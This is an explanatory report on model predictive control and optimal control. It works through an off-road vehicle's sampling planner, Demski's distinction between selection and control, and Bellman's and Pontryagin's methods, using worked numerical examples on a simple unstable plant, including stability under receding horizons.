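# Model predictive control and optimal control: search inside a feedback loop

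## What a planning controller is, and what selection and control mean

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer repeatedly plans a short way ahead. In each round, it uses a model of the system to compare possible sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, measures the result and plans again. The method grew out of control engineering and optimal control theory in the 1960s, and engineers now use it to run chemical plants, robots and vehicles.

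*High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller of this kind that steers a full-size off-road vehicle over the ruts and ridges of a Michigan trail park. In each round, the controller draws about 204,000 random steering sequences, each made up of sixteen quarter-second commands that cover four seconds of driving. It simulates and scores the drive each sequence would produce, using a terrain map the team made beforehand from drone photographs. It then keeps the sequence with the best score and discards the rest. The vehicle begins to carry out the first command, and the next round starts from wherever the vehicle is by then.

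A recent laptop can run up to 80 of these rounds a second. The older laptop carried in the car during the field trials ran about 8. Even at that rate, a new sequence arrives about every 0.12 seconds, before the first quarter-second command has finished, so the other fifteen commands never reach the wheels. The simulation uses them only to predict where the first command leads.

Control engineers call the real system under control the *plant*, which here is the vehicle on actual soil. Its *state* is the set of variables that describe it at a given moment. This vehicle's state has thirteen numbers, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, and one for the steering angle. The *input* is whatever the controller can set, here how fast the steering angle changes. The *model* is the controller's rule for predicting the next state from the present state and input. Baxter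 and colleagues model the vehicle as a single rigid body on four damped springs, with weightless wheels. The real vehicle has heavy wheels and a flexing frame, and much of the theory of MPC concerns such differences between model and plant.

A *plan* is a fixed sequence of future inputs, also called open-loop because later measurements do not alter it. The *horizon* is the number of steps the plan covers, sixteen here. The score is a *cost*, so lower is better, and it usually has two parts, a *stage cost* for each step and a *terminal cost* for where the plan ends. The vehicle's cost grows by 5 units for every second of driving, with a further charge for fast steering. The terminal cost is 15 units for each metre between the vehicle and its goal at the end of the four seconds. Driving into an obstacle, leaving the path or tipping far enough to roll over adds a million units or more per second,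 which far outweighs the other terms. Baxter and colleagues chose the ordinary weights by hand, watching how the vehicle drove on flat ground.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an input for every state. Although nobody writes this rule down for a planning controller, the controller as a whole acts as a policy, because a round of search returns a steering command for any state the vehicle might be in.

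### Feedback without search, and search without feedback

A thermostat is also a controller, but a much simpler one. It measures the temperature of a room and turns the heater on when the reading falls below the target. This rule is a complete policy, with no model, horizon or comparison of alternatives. It still holds the temperature steady when doors open, the weather changes or more people come in, which are disturbances listed in a University of Illinois control course.

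Stanford's lecture slides *Feedback control systems* include a good example of how much feedback can do without foresight. A heated plate should be at 150°F in a 70°F room, and each watt of power warms it by one degree, so 80 watts is exactly right and no sensor is necessary. But if the room is really at 65°F, the plate settles five degrees too cold. If the room is at 70°F but each watt delivers only 0.9 of a degree, it settles eight degrees too cold. Feedback reduces these errors by measuring the plate's temperature and adjusting the power by k watts for every degree of error. With k = 9, the five-degree error shrinks to half a degree, even if the designer doesn't know the room is colder than expected.

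The off-road vehicle also contains a loop of this type. A PID controller regulates its speed, setting the throttle from the current speed error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A search over 204,000 futures determines the steering, while the throttle comes from the PID controller's short formula.

The reverse case is a route that someone computes once and the car follows without measuring anything along the way. In *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint describes a car that only ever has to drive between two precisely known places along a precisely known path, so engineers can hard-code every turn. Even if the search behind the route was excellent, no measurement changes what the car does once it is moving. Flint points out that this design fails as soon as there is other traffic whose positions nobody knew in advance.

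A fixed plan can fail on an empty road too. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) teaches its control students that open-loop control can never stabilize an unstable plant, meaning one that moves away from its target when left alone. You can check this by hand on a plant whose state is a single number, x(next) = 2x + u, with stage cost x² + u². This plant is the standard example from here on. With no input, its state doubles at every step, so under any fixed plan an error of 0.01 in the first measurement grows to more than 10 within ten steps.

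For years, the dominant approach in driverless cars was a compromise between the blind route and the planning controller. The winners of the Grand and Urban Challenges, races for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA, first planned a path and then used a feedback law to keep the car on it. As Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) explain in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, the path planner typically uses a very coarse model of how the car moves, so it may produce a path the car cannot drive or rule out a fast manoeuvre the car could manage. They merged planning and feedback control into one stage. Their one-fifth-scale car used sampling to re-plan 40 times a second and covered more than 100 kilometres of a dirt track in over 1,700 laps.

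Flint calls a controller like this a two-level adaptive system. The search is itself a feedback loop that moves step by step toward a good plan. It runs inside a larger loop in which the car moves, the surroundings respond and the sensors send back new measurements.

### Selection and control

Both loops optimize something, but Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that they are different kinds of process, not the same process at different speeds. He starts from a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, to measure optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities, and finds that this space is not always of the same kind.

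In a *selection* process, the space of options is laid out explicitly. The process can try any option, gets a score for each one it tries, and outputs a single choice. Trying one option does not change how good another is, and only the final output matters, so a bad candidate wastes only computing time. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a solution, scores it and tries again. The vehicle's search fits even better, because its candidates are independent random draws, the computer scores them all on the same scale, and the 204,287 rejected candidates have no effect on what the vehicle does.

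A *control* process follows only one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and moves its fins but cannot repeat an approach. Each decision affects both the result and the options that remain. The target the missile hits is small only relative to a space of counterfactuals, the outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

This makes control much harder to measure. For a selection process, one can compare the output with an option picked at random from the same list. For a controller, one has to decide what would have happened otherwise, what counts as an unoptimized baseline and, if the machine has no explicit internal goal, what it was trying to achieve. Baxter and colleagues used a rival planner as their baseline. In simulation they started both planners from matched initial conditions, fifty times for each combination of route, speed and terrain detail,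 which is about as close as an engineer gets to a counterfactual, but on the real hillside they could only drive the route again.

Demski was replying to an account of mesa-optimizers, which are optimizers that arise inside a system through training. Under that account, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. This rule sensibly excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. It also excludes thermostats and living plants, and perhaps guided missiles, if they steer by formula. Demski doesn't think the rule is simply wrong, but he suspects that things become agent-like before search appears.

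A chess program does both control and selection. It is a controller because it has to play each game well and every move matters. It chooses each move by selection, examining many possible moves and evaluating each separately. Demski describes this as "implementing a control process using a selection process" and considers it the best known way to build very powerful controllers.

*Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas, 2024) treats a chess game as a controlled system. The position is the state, the move is the input, and the opponent's reply is a disturbance, an influence on the system that the controller does not set. For each legal move, the program uses one chess engine to predict the reply and another to score the resulting position, then plays the move with the best score. It repeats the procedure after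 the real opponent replies. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, finds the architecture of MPC very similar to that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. Both programs combine training before the game with computation during it.

### Two ways to measure one machine

A controller with a search inside it can therefore be judged in two ways, and Demski gives a measure for each. Its quality as a selector is how good an option it picks according to its own model, and its quality as a controller is how well it achieves its goals in the real environment. He compares this to the difference between a map and the territory. The search is limited by its model, but the actions it chooses take effect in the real environment.

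In chess, a program can do well at selection but badly at control when it predicts too weak an opponent. Gundawar and colleagues warn that their program may then choose a poor or even catastrophic move, because the weak reply in the model leads to a position that the evaluating engine scores highly. The move is the best one against the predicted opponent, but the real opponent may reply better.

Baxter and colleagues ran their vehicle's search a second time with a cruder model, using the same number of candidates. This model keeps the vehicle flat against the ground and has no suspension. To prevent rollovers, it limits sideways acceleration to about 0.51 times gravity, the point at which the real vehicle would tip on level ground. But the soil at the test site could provide only about 0.4 times gravity of sideways grip, so at constant speed no steering sequence could break the limit inside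 the model, and every candidate passed the rollover test. The real vehicle can still roll on such ground because bumps and a bouncing suspension can tip it, and the crude model includes neither.

In the field trials, at speeds of up to 5.5 metres per second, neither version rolled the vehicle. The version with the cruder model failed one of its 24 runs. The vehicle slipped left after a rough ridge, could not make the banked right turn that followed, and headed for some trees until the safety driver took over. The version with the better model completed all 24 of its runs. A single failure is weak evidence, and the 9,900 simulated runs, at up to 10 metres per second, are stronger. In those, the better model had the higher success rate in 52% of the conditions and the lower rate in 8%, with ties in the rest. However, the simulator is itself a model of the vehicle, though far more detailed than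 either planner's.

One question throughout this report is where selection ends and control begins in such machines. The boundary in the vehicle is less clear than it looks. The search runs on the laptop and the control happens on the hill, but each round of search starts from a state that earlier rounds helped bring about. Demski tried several criteria for the boundary and was satisfied with none of them.

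The other question is how closely a planning controller matches a planning agent, meaning something that pursues goals by thinking ahead. The controller has a model, a cost function that works like a preference, and plans that it revises as measurements come in, which covers a good part of what people usually mean by a planning agent. Flint gives reasons for caution on both sides of the comparison. A car that simulates traffic is predicting drivers who will react to what the car does, so the future it simulates depends on the outcome of the simulation. And a tree regrows a lost limb and shifts its roots when the water moves, more robustly than any machine yet built, although as far as anyone knows it runs no search.

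## Optimal control: computing a plan or a policy

The off-road vehicle's search returns the best of the steering sequences it sampled, but a better one may well exist that isn't close to any of them. Optimal control theory is about finding the best of all possible sequences, and mathematicians in the United States and the Soviet Union worked out two ways to do this in the 1950s. The American Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which produces a policy, and Lev Pontryagin and two of his former students in Moscow developed the maximum principle, which produces a plan.

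In discrete time the problem has a starting state x(0) and a model f:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

With a stage cost g and a terminal cost E, the task is to choose the inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that make this total as small as possible:

g(x(0), u(0)) + … + g(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + E(x(N))

Inputs and states often have limits. In *Dynamic Programming and Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Boedecker and Diehl (2025) enforce these limits by assigning infinite cost to any input or state outside them, a stricter version of the million-unit penalties used for the off-road vehicle.

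In the standard example, the state follows x(next) = 2x + u and the stage cost is x² + u². If the state starts at x(0) = 1 with three steps to go and no terminal cost, then with no input it goes from 1 to 2 to 4, for a total cost of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. A first input of −2 brings the state to zero in one step, for a total of 1 + 4 = 5. Both methods find the best three-step plan, which has a total cost of 4.

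### Bellman's recursion

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, starts from the classical approach of the time, which was to consider every possible sequence of decisions, compute the result of each and take the best. With 100 possible inputs at each of ten steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. Bellman thought this amount of computation, which "makes even a modern computing machine cringe", came from asking for too much information. To act well now, you need only a rule that gives the present decision from the present state, not the whole list of later decisions. Bellman (1956), in *Dynamic Programming*, described this as a change in the "concept of a solution". Two decisions at each of ten stages make a problem in twenty variables, but a rule for one stage at a time involves only two.

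The rule rests on Bellman's principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision of an optimal policy is, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it leads to. Otherwise, a better continuation would lower the total cost. Lall's *Linear quadratic regulator* illustrates this with flights. If the cheapest route from San Francisco to New York goes through Denver, its second part must be the cheapest route from Denver to New York. So one can work backward from New York, finding the lowest cost from each airport and reusing those costs for airports farther away.

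For a controlled plant, let Vₙ(x) be the lowest cost attainable from state x with n steps left. This is the value function. With no steps left it equals the terminal cost, and every longer case follows from the one before:

Vₙ(x) = the minimum over u of [ g(x, u) + Vₙ₋₁( f(x, u) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation. In the standard example you can solve it with school algebra. With one step left, the cost is x² + u², so the best input is zero and V₁ = x². With two steps left, the cost is x² + u² + (2x + u)². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −x and V₂ = 3x². The value function stays a multiple of x² however many steps one adds. If it is Px² with some number of steps left, then with one more step the best input and the new multiple are

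u = −2P/(1 + P) · x  and  P(next) = 1 + 4P/(1 + P)

| Steps left | P (lowest cost is Px²) | Gain K (best input is −Kx) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.231 | 1.615 |
| no end | 4.236 | 1.618 |

Each row of this calculation holds for every x, wherever the plant starts, so the result is a policy. For plants with several state variables, P and K become matrices. Engineers call the calculation the Riccati recursion and the resulting controller a linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. Lall notes that P usually settles quickly as one works backward, and that engineers very widely use the resulting constant gain.

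With no last step, the value function is the same on both sides of the Bellman equation, so the recursion becomes P = 1 + 4P/(1 + P), or P² − 4P − 1 = 0. The solution is P = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. The gain is 1.618, so the closed-loop factor is 2 − 1.618 = 0.382 and the state shrinks by more than half at every step. The other root, 2 − √5 ≈ −0.236, is ruled out because the cost is a sum of squares and can't be negative. Its input would also drive the state away from zero, multiplying it by 2.618 at each step.

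You can check that no other inputs do better. For any state and any input at all,

x² + u² = 4.236x² − 4.236(2x + u)² + 5.236(u + 1.618x)²

When this is summed over all steps, most of the first two terms cancel, because 2x + u is the next step's x. For every input sequence that brings the state to zero, the total cost is therefore 4.236·x(0)² plus 5.236 times the sum of the squared departures from the policy u = −1.618x. Sequences that don't bring the state to zero have infinite cost. The input −2 from above departs from the policy once, by 0.382, which adds 0.764 to 4.236 and gives a total cost of exactly 5. *Discrete Optimization*, a set of lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm, uses the same cancellation to prove the general result. If the stage cost grows at least as fast as the squares of state and input, then any strictly positive function that solves the Bellman equation is the value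 function, and its policy steers the plant to zero from every starting state.

### The price of an answer for every state

Most value functions have no formula as short as Px², so they are usually stored as a table with one entry for each state on a grid. With 100 grid states, 100 inputs and ten steps, the recursion needs 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 comparisons, while there are 10²⁰ input sequences to check from a single starting state. The recursion also works for models that have no useful derivative, because it only compares entries in the table. In a teaching example by Boedecker and Diehl, a government chooses each week how far to let an epidemic spread, and the model jumps because it rounds the number of infected people down to a whole number.

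The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, count the entries for 100 grid values per variable. One variable needs 100 entries, two need 10,000, three need a million and five need ten billion. A million entries already exceeded the fast memory of the time. The off-road vehicle's thirteen variables would need 10²⁶. Faster machines raise the limit by a variable or two, since each new variable multiplies the table by 100.

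Bellman and Dreyfus proposed storing the coefficients of a polynomial instead of the table. A polynomial of degree five in five variables has 252 coefficients, compared with ten billion grid points. They tested this on a plant that is almost the standard example, x(next) = 2x − x² + u, with a cost on the squares of state and input. At x = 1 the polynomial gave a cost of 1.782 and the grid gave 1.77. The two agree well, but the test plant had only one state variable, so a table would have worked just as well. The method also needs a value function smooth enough for a low-degree polynomial to fit.

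### Pontryagin's principle

*Discovery of the Maximum Principle in Optimal Control* (Gamkrelidze, 2003) describes how Pontryagin's method began. Gamkrelidze was one of the two former students who worked on it with Pontryagin. In the spring of 1955, two Air Force colonels brought the Steklov Institute a problem about optimal aircraft manoeuvres, with five differential equations and three controls. Two of the controls had limits and entered the equations linearly. The classical calculus of variations could not determine them because it looks for points where a derivative is zero, and the best setting of such a control usually lies at one of its limits. Pontryagin, until then a leading topologist, found a first set of conditions in three sleepless nights. Gamkrelidze then studied second-order effects and noticed that one expression kept reappearing in all the conditions, and this became the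 Hamiltonian of the final theorem. *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle* (2012) lists Magnus Hestenes, Rufus Isaacs and Bellman as the group's American rivals.

Gamkrelidze's account is in continuous time, but the discrete version is easier to follow. KTH derives it by treating the model as a constraint on the plan and attaching a price to each step of it. The price λ(k), called the costate, is what one more unit of state at step k would add to the total cost. The Hamiltonian is the present stage cost plus the next state valued at that price:

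H = g(x, u) + λ(k+1) · f(x, u)

An optimal plan must meet three conditions. The states follow the model forward from x(0). The costates follow λ(k) = ∂H/∂x backward, starting from the gradient of the terminal cost. The input satisfies ∂H/∂u = 0 at every step.

In the standard example H is x² + u² + λ(k+1)(2x + u), which gives

λ(k) = 2x(k) + 2λ(k+1)  and  u(k) = −λ(k+1)/2

To first order, an extra unit of state adds 2x to the current step's cost and becomes two extra units at the next step, each of which raises the remaining cost by the next step's λ. With three steps and no terminal cost, λ(3) must be zero.

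The state is known only at the start and the costate only at the end. One way to handle this is to guess λ(0), run both equations forward and check the resulting λ(3). From x(0) = 1, a guess of 6 gives λ(3) = −2 and a guess of 10 gives λ(3) = +2. Because all the equations are linear, the answer lies halfway between the guesses, at 8. Pontryagin's early picture, as Gamkrelidze describes it, was similar. He fixed the starting state, let the auxiliary variables start from every possible value and looked for the optimal path among the results.

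| Step | State x | Input u | Costate λ | P from the recursion | 2Px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs match those from Bellman's gains of 1.5, 1 and 0, and the stage costs add up to 4. The last input is zero because the state it leads to has no cost. Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, finds that control effort also eases off at the end for this plant when the cost depends only on the input and the state has to stay between −2 and 2.

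The last two columns show how the methods connect. The costate, 2Px, is the slope of the value function Px². Stanford University's *LQR via Lagrange multipliers* (2009) proves this one step at a time, backward from the end. Its cost includes a factor of one half, so its costate is Px. Todorov's *Pontryagin's maximum principle* (2012) states the general rule that the costate is the gradient of the optimal cost-to-go.

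The costate matches the slope of the value function even though it holds later inputs fixed, while the value function lets them adjust. At an optimum, a small change in any input leaves the total cost nearly unchanged, so adjusting the inputs makes no first-order difference. Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma (2026), in *The maximum principle for discrete-time control systems and applications to dynamic games*, write the costate as an explicit sum of the effects of extra state on the cost at each step. Here a small extra amount at the start doubles at each step, so λ(0) = 2·1 + 2·(2·0.5) + 4·(2·0.5) = 8. From a start of 1.01, the policy's cost is 4.0804 and the unchanged plan's cost is 4.0821. Both are about 0.08 above the original 4, which is 8 times the extra 0.01.

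With no last step, the costate has no required final value. The two equations have some solutions in which the state is multiplied by 0.382 at each step and others in which it is multiplied by 2.618. Only the shrinking solution has a finite cost. It starts from λ(0) = 8.472, which is twice 4.236, and its inputs again follow u = −1.618x.

### Why the conditions are only necessary

Pontryagin's conditions compare a plan only with its close neighbours, so several plans can meet them and some of those may be bad. Suppose a cart starts at 0, halfway between docks at −1 and +1, and moves by u in a single step. The only cost is (x² − 1)², where x is its final position. Staying put meets every condition, because the slope of the cost at 0 is zero, so the costate is zero too. But staying put costs 1, the highest cost anywhere between the docks, while driving to either dock costs nothing.

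The conditions are sufficient when no such hollows and humps exist. Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma, who maximize a return, show that this holds if the set of plans is convex, the total return is concave and the returns satisfy a mild bound. When minimizing a cost, the total cost must instead be a convex function of the plan, shaped like a single bowl. The standard example has such a cost, so its solution is the best possible plan.

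In Pontryagin's final version of the maximum principle, the optimal input at each moment maximizes the Hamiltonian over all allowed inputs, which lets the principle handle controls at their limits. When minimizing a cost, as here, the optimal input minimizes the Hamiltonian instead. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Maximum principle* warns that this can fail in discrete time, even where it holds for the continuous counterpart. For a one-step example, let x(1) = u, with stage cost −u² and terminal cost 2x². The total cost is u², so the best input is 0 and the costate there is 0. The Hamiltonian is then −u², which is largest at the best input, when it should be smallest. The Hamiltonian includes the terminal cost only through its slope at the optimal state, the costate, and omits how that slope grows as the state moves away. This omission matters in discrete time because each step has a fixed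 length, whereas in continuous time an input can change so briefly that the state hardly moves.

### Where plan and policy part

If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant, the optimal plan and the optimal policy give the same result. Boedecker and Diehl get the plan from the policy by running the policy forward in the model and recording the inputs. The model and the plant start in the same state, so the policy gives both the same first input, which takes both to the same second state, and so on to the end.

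The argument no longer holds once a single state differs from the plan. Suppose the standard example has ten steps to go and the plan is computed for x(0) = 1, but the plant is at 1.01. The total cost under the policy is 4.32, barely more than the 4.24 expected. Under the plan it is 39.3, because the initial error doubles at every step, as the previous section showed, and the planned inputs were right only for states that the plant no longer visits.

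When the plant is unstable and the horizon is infinite, changing one input of the plan even slightly makes the total infinite if the other inputs stay the same. Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma's infinite-horizon theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the sum behind the costate still converges when one input changes slightly. An infinite open-loop plan is hardly usable for an unstable plant, although the policy that generates it takes only one multiplication per step.

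According to KTH, dynamic programming is robust but requires a lot of computation, because it finds the best input for every state, including those a disturbance might produce. Pontryagin's method is generally easier to compute, but its solution applies only to one starting state.

Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma give one exception, though they don't remark on it. An investor consumes a fraction of a fortune each year and the rest grows by a factor r. Utility is consumption to the power 1 − γ, and each later year counts β times as much as the one before. Pontryagin's conditions give the same fraction every year, 1 − (rβ)^(1/γ)/r. With r = 1.05, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, that is about 15%. The formula does not depend on wealth, so if the investor unexpectedly loses half the fortune, the fixed plan is still optimal for the rest. How much worse a plan does than a policy depends on how much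 the best input varies with the state. In the standard example it varies a lot, and the plant amplifies every error.

### What each method searches, and when

Boedecker and Diehl describe dynamic programming as an efficient form of exhaustive search, covering all possible inputs in all possible circumstances. The computer performs selection in Demski's sense many thousands of times, scoring the available inputs at each grid state and keeping one. All of this can happen before the plant moves. Afterwards the controller only looks up an entry, which involves no more search than a thermostat does. Bertsekas draws a similar line between off-line training and on-line play, and here almost no computation is left for the on-line part.

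Pontryagin's method searches much less. For a plant with thirteen state variables, the guessing procedure adjusts thirteen starting costates, however long the horizon is. The result is a candidate plan that may be the best only among nearby plans. Lall describes another approach for nonlinear plants, which starts with any plan, approximates the plant by a linear one around the path that plan produces, solves this easier problem exactly, corrects the plan and repeats. According to Lall's slides, the procedure sometimes converges, and sometimes converges to the best plan overall. Both approaches compute a plan for a single starting state, so a new state requires a new computation.

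In the standard example, solving P² − 4P − 1 = 0 gives the controller u = −1.618x without scoring any candidate input sequences. From every starting state, the inputs this controller produces outperform every other sequence, so no search could improve on them. Demski was responding to a definition of an optimizer that requires internal search, and that definition would exclude this controller.

Algebra does the same for a few very different problems. Bellman's 1954 paper considers a problem with two gold mines and one digging machine. Each time the machine is used in either mine, it may dig up a share of the gold there or break for good. The best rule is to dig where the expected gold from the next attempt is largest relative to the expected loss. Bellman adds that this rule can fail in more complicated versions, as a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro shows.

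Many real plants, such as the off-road vehicle, have too many variables for a table and no convenient algebraic solution. For these, Boedecker and Diehl point to classical MPC, which computes only the optimal path from the plant's current state. Computing one path is feasible where computing a table is not, but the path is only a plan, so the controller has to keep replacing it.

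## Receding-horizon control and why short horizons can fail

A planning controller keeps replacing its plan by repeating one short procedure at every time step:

1. Measure the plant's present state x.
2. Use the model to search for the inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) with the lowest total of N stage costs plus the terminal cost, if there is one. Only sequences that keep the inputs and the predicted states within their limits count.
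3. Apply u(0) to the plant.
4. Discard u(1), …, u(N−1), or keep them only as a first guess for the next search.
5. At the next time step, start again from the measurement.

The plan always covers N steps, so its end moves one step further into the future each time the controller replans, which is why engineers also call the method *receding-horizon control*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as a way to embed feedback in open-loop optimization.

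Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, explain that the controller always applies the input that Bellman's recursion gives for the present state with N steps left. The number of steps left stays at N because the horizon moves forward with the plant. With N = 3, the controller for the standard example uses the gain of 1.5 every time and never uses the gains of 1 and 0 that follow it in a three-step plan.

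### Origins, constraints and present use

The Soviet researcher Propoi published the idea of receding-horizon control in 1963, in a paper on designing automatic systems with linear programming. According to *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013), other researchers reinvented it several times that decade, but it had little impact because computers were too slow. *Teaching MPC* (Faulwasser, Lucia and colleagues, 2021) also traces it to 1967 work by Lee and Markus.

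In the 1970s engineers began to use the method in chemical plants, which change slowly enough that a computer had time to solve an optimization problem between measurements. Chen and Allgöwer (1998) date the history of MPC from papers by Richalet and colleagues in 1978 and by Cutler and Ramaker in 1980. These engineers wanted to use computers to control processes with limits, several interacting variables and uncertain behaviour. Bertsekas notes that the name "model predictive control" comes from this industrial work.

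The theory came later, for linear models in the 1980s and for nonlinear ones in the 1990s. Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues surveyed the stability results in *Constrained model predictive control* (2000), which Grüne thinks was probably the first paper to develop the conditions for the standard proof systematically.

The handling of constraints was a large part of MPC's appeal. A valve cannot open past fully open, even if the controller commands it to. Traditional designs start with a controller that ignores limits and modify it afterwards. MPC includes the limits in its search, so it can start slowing a reaction early if it predicts too little cooling later. Rawlings and colleagues distinguish limits on inputs, which are often physical, from limits on states, which are usually goals for safety or product quality. A disturbance can make a state limit impossible to meet, so engineers often let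 the plan violate it with a large penalty.

Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, list robotics, process control, energy systems and autonomous driving among the current uses of MPC. They find that engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and expensive and the model is suited to optimization. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, works well where data is easy to generate in large amounts. MPC can also guarantee that the system stays within its limits, at least in the model.

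Model predictive control is now fast enough for far more plants than it used to be. Faulwasser and colleagues cite a nonlinear controller from 2001 that updated its plan for a laboratory-scale plant every ten seconds. Ten years later, other groups reported thousands of updates per second for nonlinear models, and by 2014 one group had reached on the order of a million per second.

### The best plan can make a bad controller

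Suppose the standard example has no limits and no terminal cost, and the controller's model is exact. The table shows what happens for different horizons, starting from x = 1.

| Horizon N | Gain K | Closed-loop factor | State after 10 steps | Cost of the first plan | Total cost actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1,024 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | infinite |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 4 | 4.333 |
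| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 4.2 | 4.238 |
| no end | 1.618 | 0.382 | 0.00007 | 4.236 | 4.236 |

With a horizon of one, the cheapest input is always zero, so the state doubles forever.

With a horizon of two, the best plan is an input of −1, which keeps the state at 1, and then an input of 0, which lets it rise to 2. The rise adds nothing to the plan's cost because it happens after the horizon ends. The controller applies only the −1, then searches again from state 1 with the horizon moved one step forward. It finds the same plan each time, so it never applies the input of 0. The state never gets closer to zero, and every step adds a cost of 2.

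In Demski's terms, this controller is a perfect selector. Its model is exact, and each plan is the best of all possible two-step plans. It still fails as a controller because the total it minimizes leaves out everything beyond the second step.

Rawlings and colleagues quote Rudolf Kalman, a founder of modern control theory, who wrote in 1960 that engineers often assumed, "tacitly and incorrectly", that an optimal control law must be stable.

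This plant is unstable on its own, but a short horizon can also destabilize a stable plant. Rawlings and colleagues construct an example whose state is the present and previous values of a single quantity. Left alone, this quantity oscillates and shrinks by about 18% per step. The stage cost mainly penalizes the difference between the previous value and two thirds of the present one, with tiny penalties on the state and the input. The main penalty is zero when the quantity grows by half at every step, so growth can add little to the cost. With a horizon of five, the controlled state grows by about 31% per step. With a horizon of seven, it shrinks by about 1% per step, because the tiny penalties add up over a longer plan. With an infinite horizon, it shrinks by about a third per step.

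### Terminal cost and terminal set

Both failures happen because nothing in the plan accounts for what comes after it. Designers can fix this by adding a terminal cost E and a *terminal set*, which is a region in which the plan has to end. To guarantee stability, the two have to fit together. Every state x in the terminal set must have an allowed input, which I will call the safe input, with these properties:

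- The next state f(x, u) is also in the terminal set.
- The terminal cost falls by at least the stage cost of the step: E(f(x, u)) ≤ E(x) − g(x, u).

The inequality means that the terminal cost at a state is at least the cost of one more step plus the terminal cost at the next state. A safe input only needs to exist, and the controller may never apply it.

In the standard example without limits, the terminal set can include every state. With E = px², the inequality holds for some input if 1 + 4p/(1 + p) ≤ p, that is, if p is at least 4.236. The infinite-horizon value function is 4.236x², and with this as the terminal cost, even a one-step horizon gives the optimal gain of 1.618.

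For most plants, no one can write down the value function, but we can often find a policy that works, compute its cost, and use that cost as E. Bertsekas calls this approach *rollout* and shows that the cost of a stable policy always satisfies the inequality. In the standard example, the crude policy u = −2x takes the state to zero in one step at a cost of 5x². With E = 5x², a one-step search minimizes x² + u² + 5(2x + u)², which gives a gain of 1.667 and a total cost of 4.25x². The best possible total is 4.236x², so a single step of search removes nearly all the excess cost of the crude policy.

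Setting the terminal cost too low can do more harm than setting it too high. With E = px² and a one-step horizon, the closed-loop factor is 2/(1 + p), so the plant settles only when p is above 1. If p is a million, the gain is almost 2 and the total cost is nearly 5x², only 18% above the best. The inequality is stricter than it needs to be, since the plant still settles for values of p between 1 and 4.236, which violate it.

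For a nonlinear plant, Rawlings and colleagues approximate the model near the target with a linear one, solve the resulting control problem, and use its cost, with a safety margin, as the terminal cost. They keep the terminal set around the target small enough that the limits hold and the margin covers the approximation error. Other designers train the terminal cost on data, as was done for AlphaZero's position evaluator.

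The off-road vehicle's terminal cost satisfies the inequality on open ground. Each second of driving adds as much cost as a third of a metre of remaining distance, so driving straight at the goal faster than a third of a metre per second lowers the terminal cost by more than the driving time adds. If a line of trees is in the way, the vehicle may have to drive away from the goal for a while, and then the inequality fails.

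### Why the cost has to fall

The stability proof compares the plan made at one time step with the plan made at the next. It assumes that the model is exact and that the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target. Let V(x) be the cost of the best N-step plan from x, including the terminal cost.

1. The controller applies u(0). Because the model is exact, the plant moves to the predicted state x(1).
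2. A candidate plan for x(1) is already available: the old inputs u(1), …, u(N−1), followed by the safe input for the old plan's final state x(N). It respects all the limits, and it ends in the terminal set because the safe input keeps the state there.
3. Compared with the old plan, the candidate no longer includes the stage cost g(x, u(0)), which the controller has just paid. It also replaces E(x(N)) with the cost of one safe step and the terminal cost after it. By the inequality, the replacement is no more expensive than E(x(N)). The candidate therefore costs at most V(x) − g(x, u(0)).
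4. The new search returns a plan at least as cheap as the candidate, so V(x(1)) ≤ V(x) − g(x, u(0)).
5. V falls at each step by at least the stage cost paid, and it can never go below zero. So all the stage costs the controller ever pays add up to at most V at the start. An endless sum of positive terms can only stay finite if the terms shrink to zero, so the state approaches the target.

In the standard example with N = 2 and E = 5x², the best plan from x = 1 is −1.625 and then −0.625. This takes the state to 0.375 and then to 0.125, at a total cost of 4.25, of which the first step accounts for 3.641. From 0.375, the candidate plan is −0.625 followed by the safe input −0.25, which takes the state to zero. Its cost is 0.609, exactly 4.25 − 3.641. The new search finds a plan with a lower cost, 0.598.

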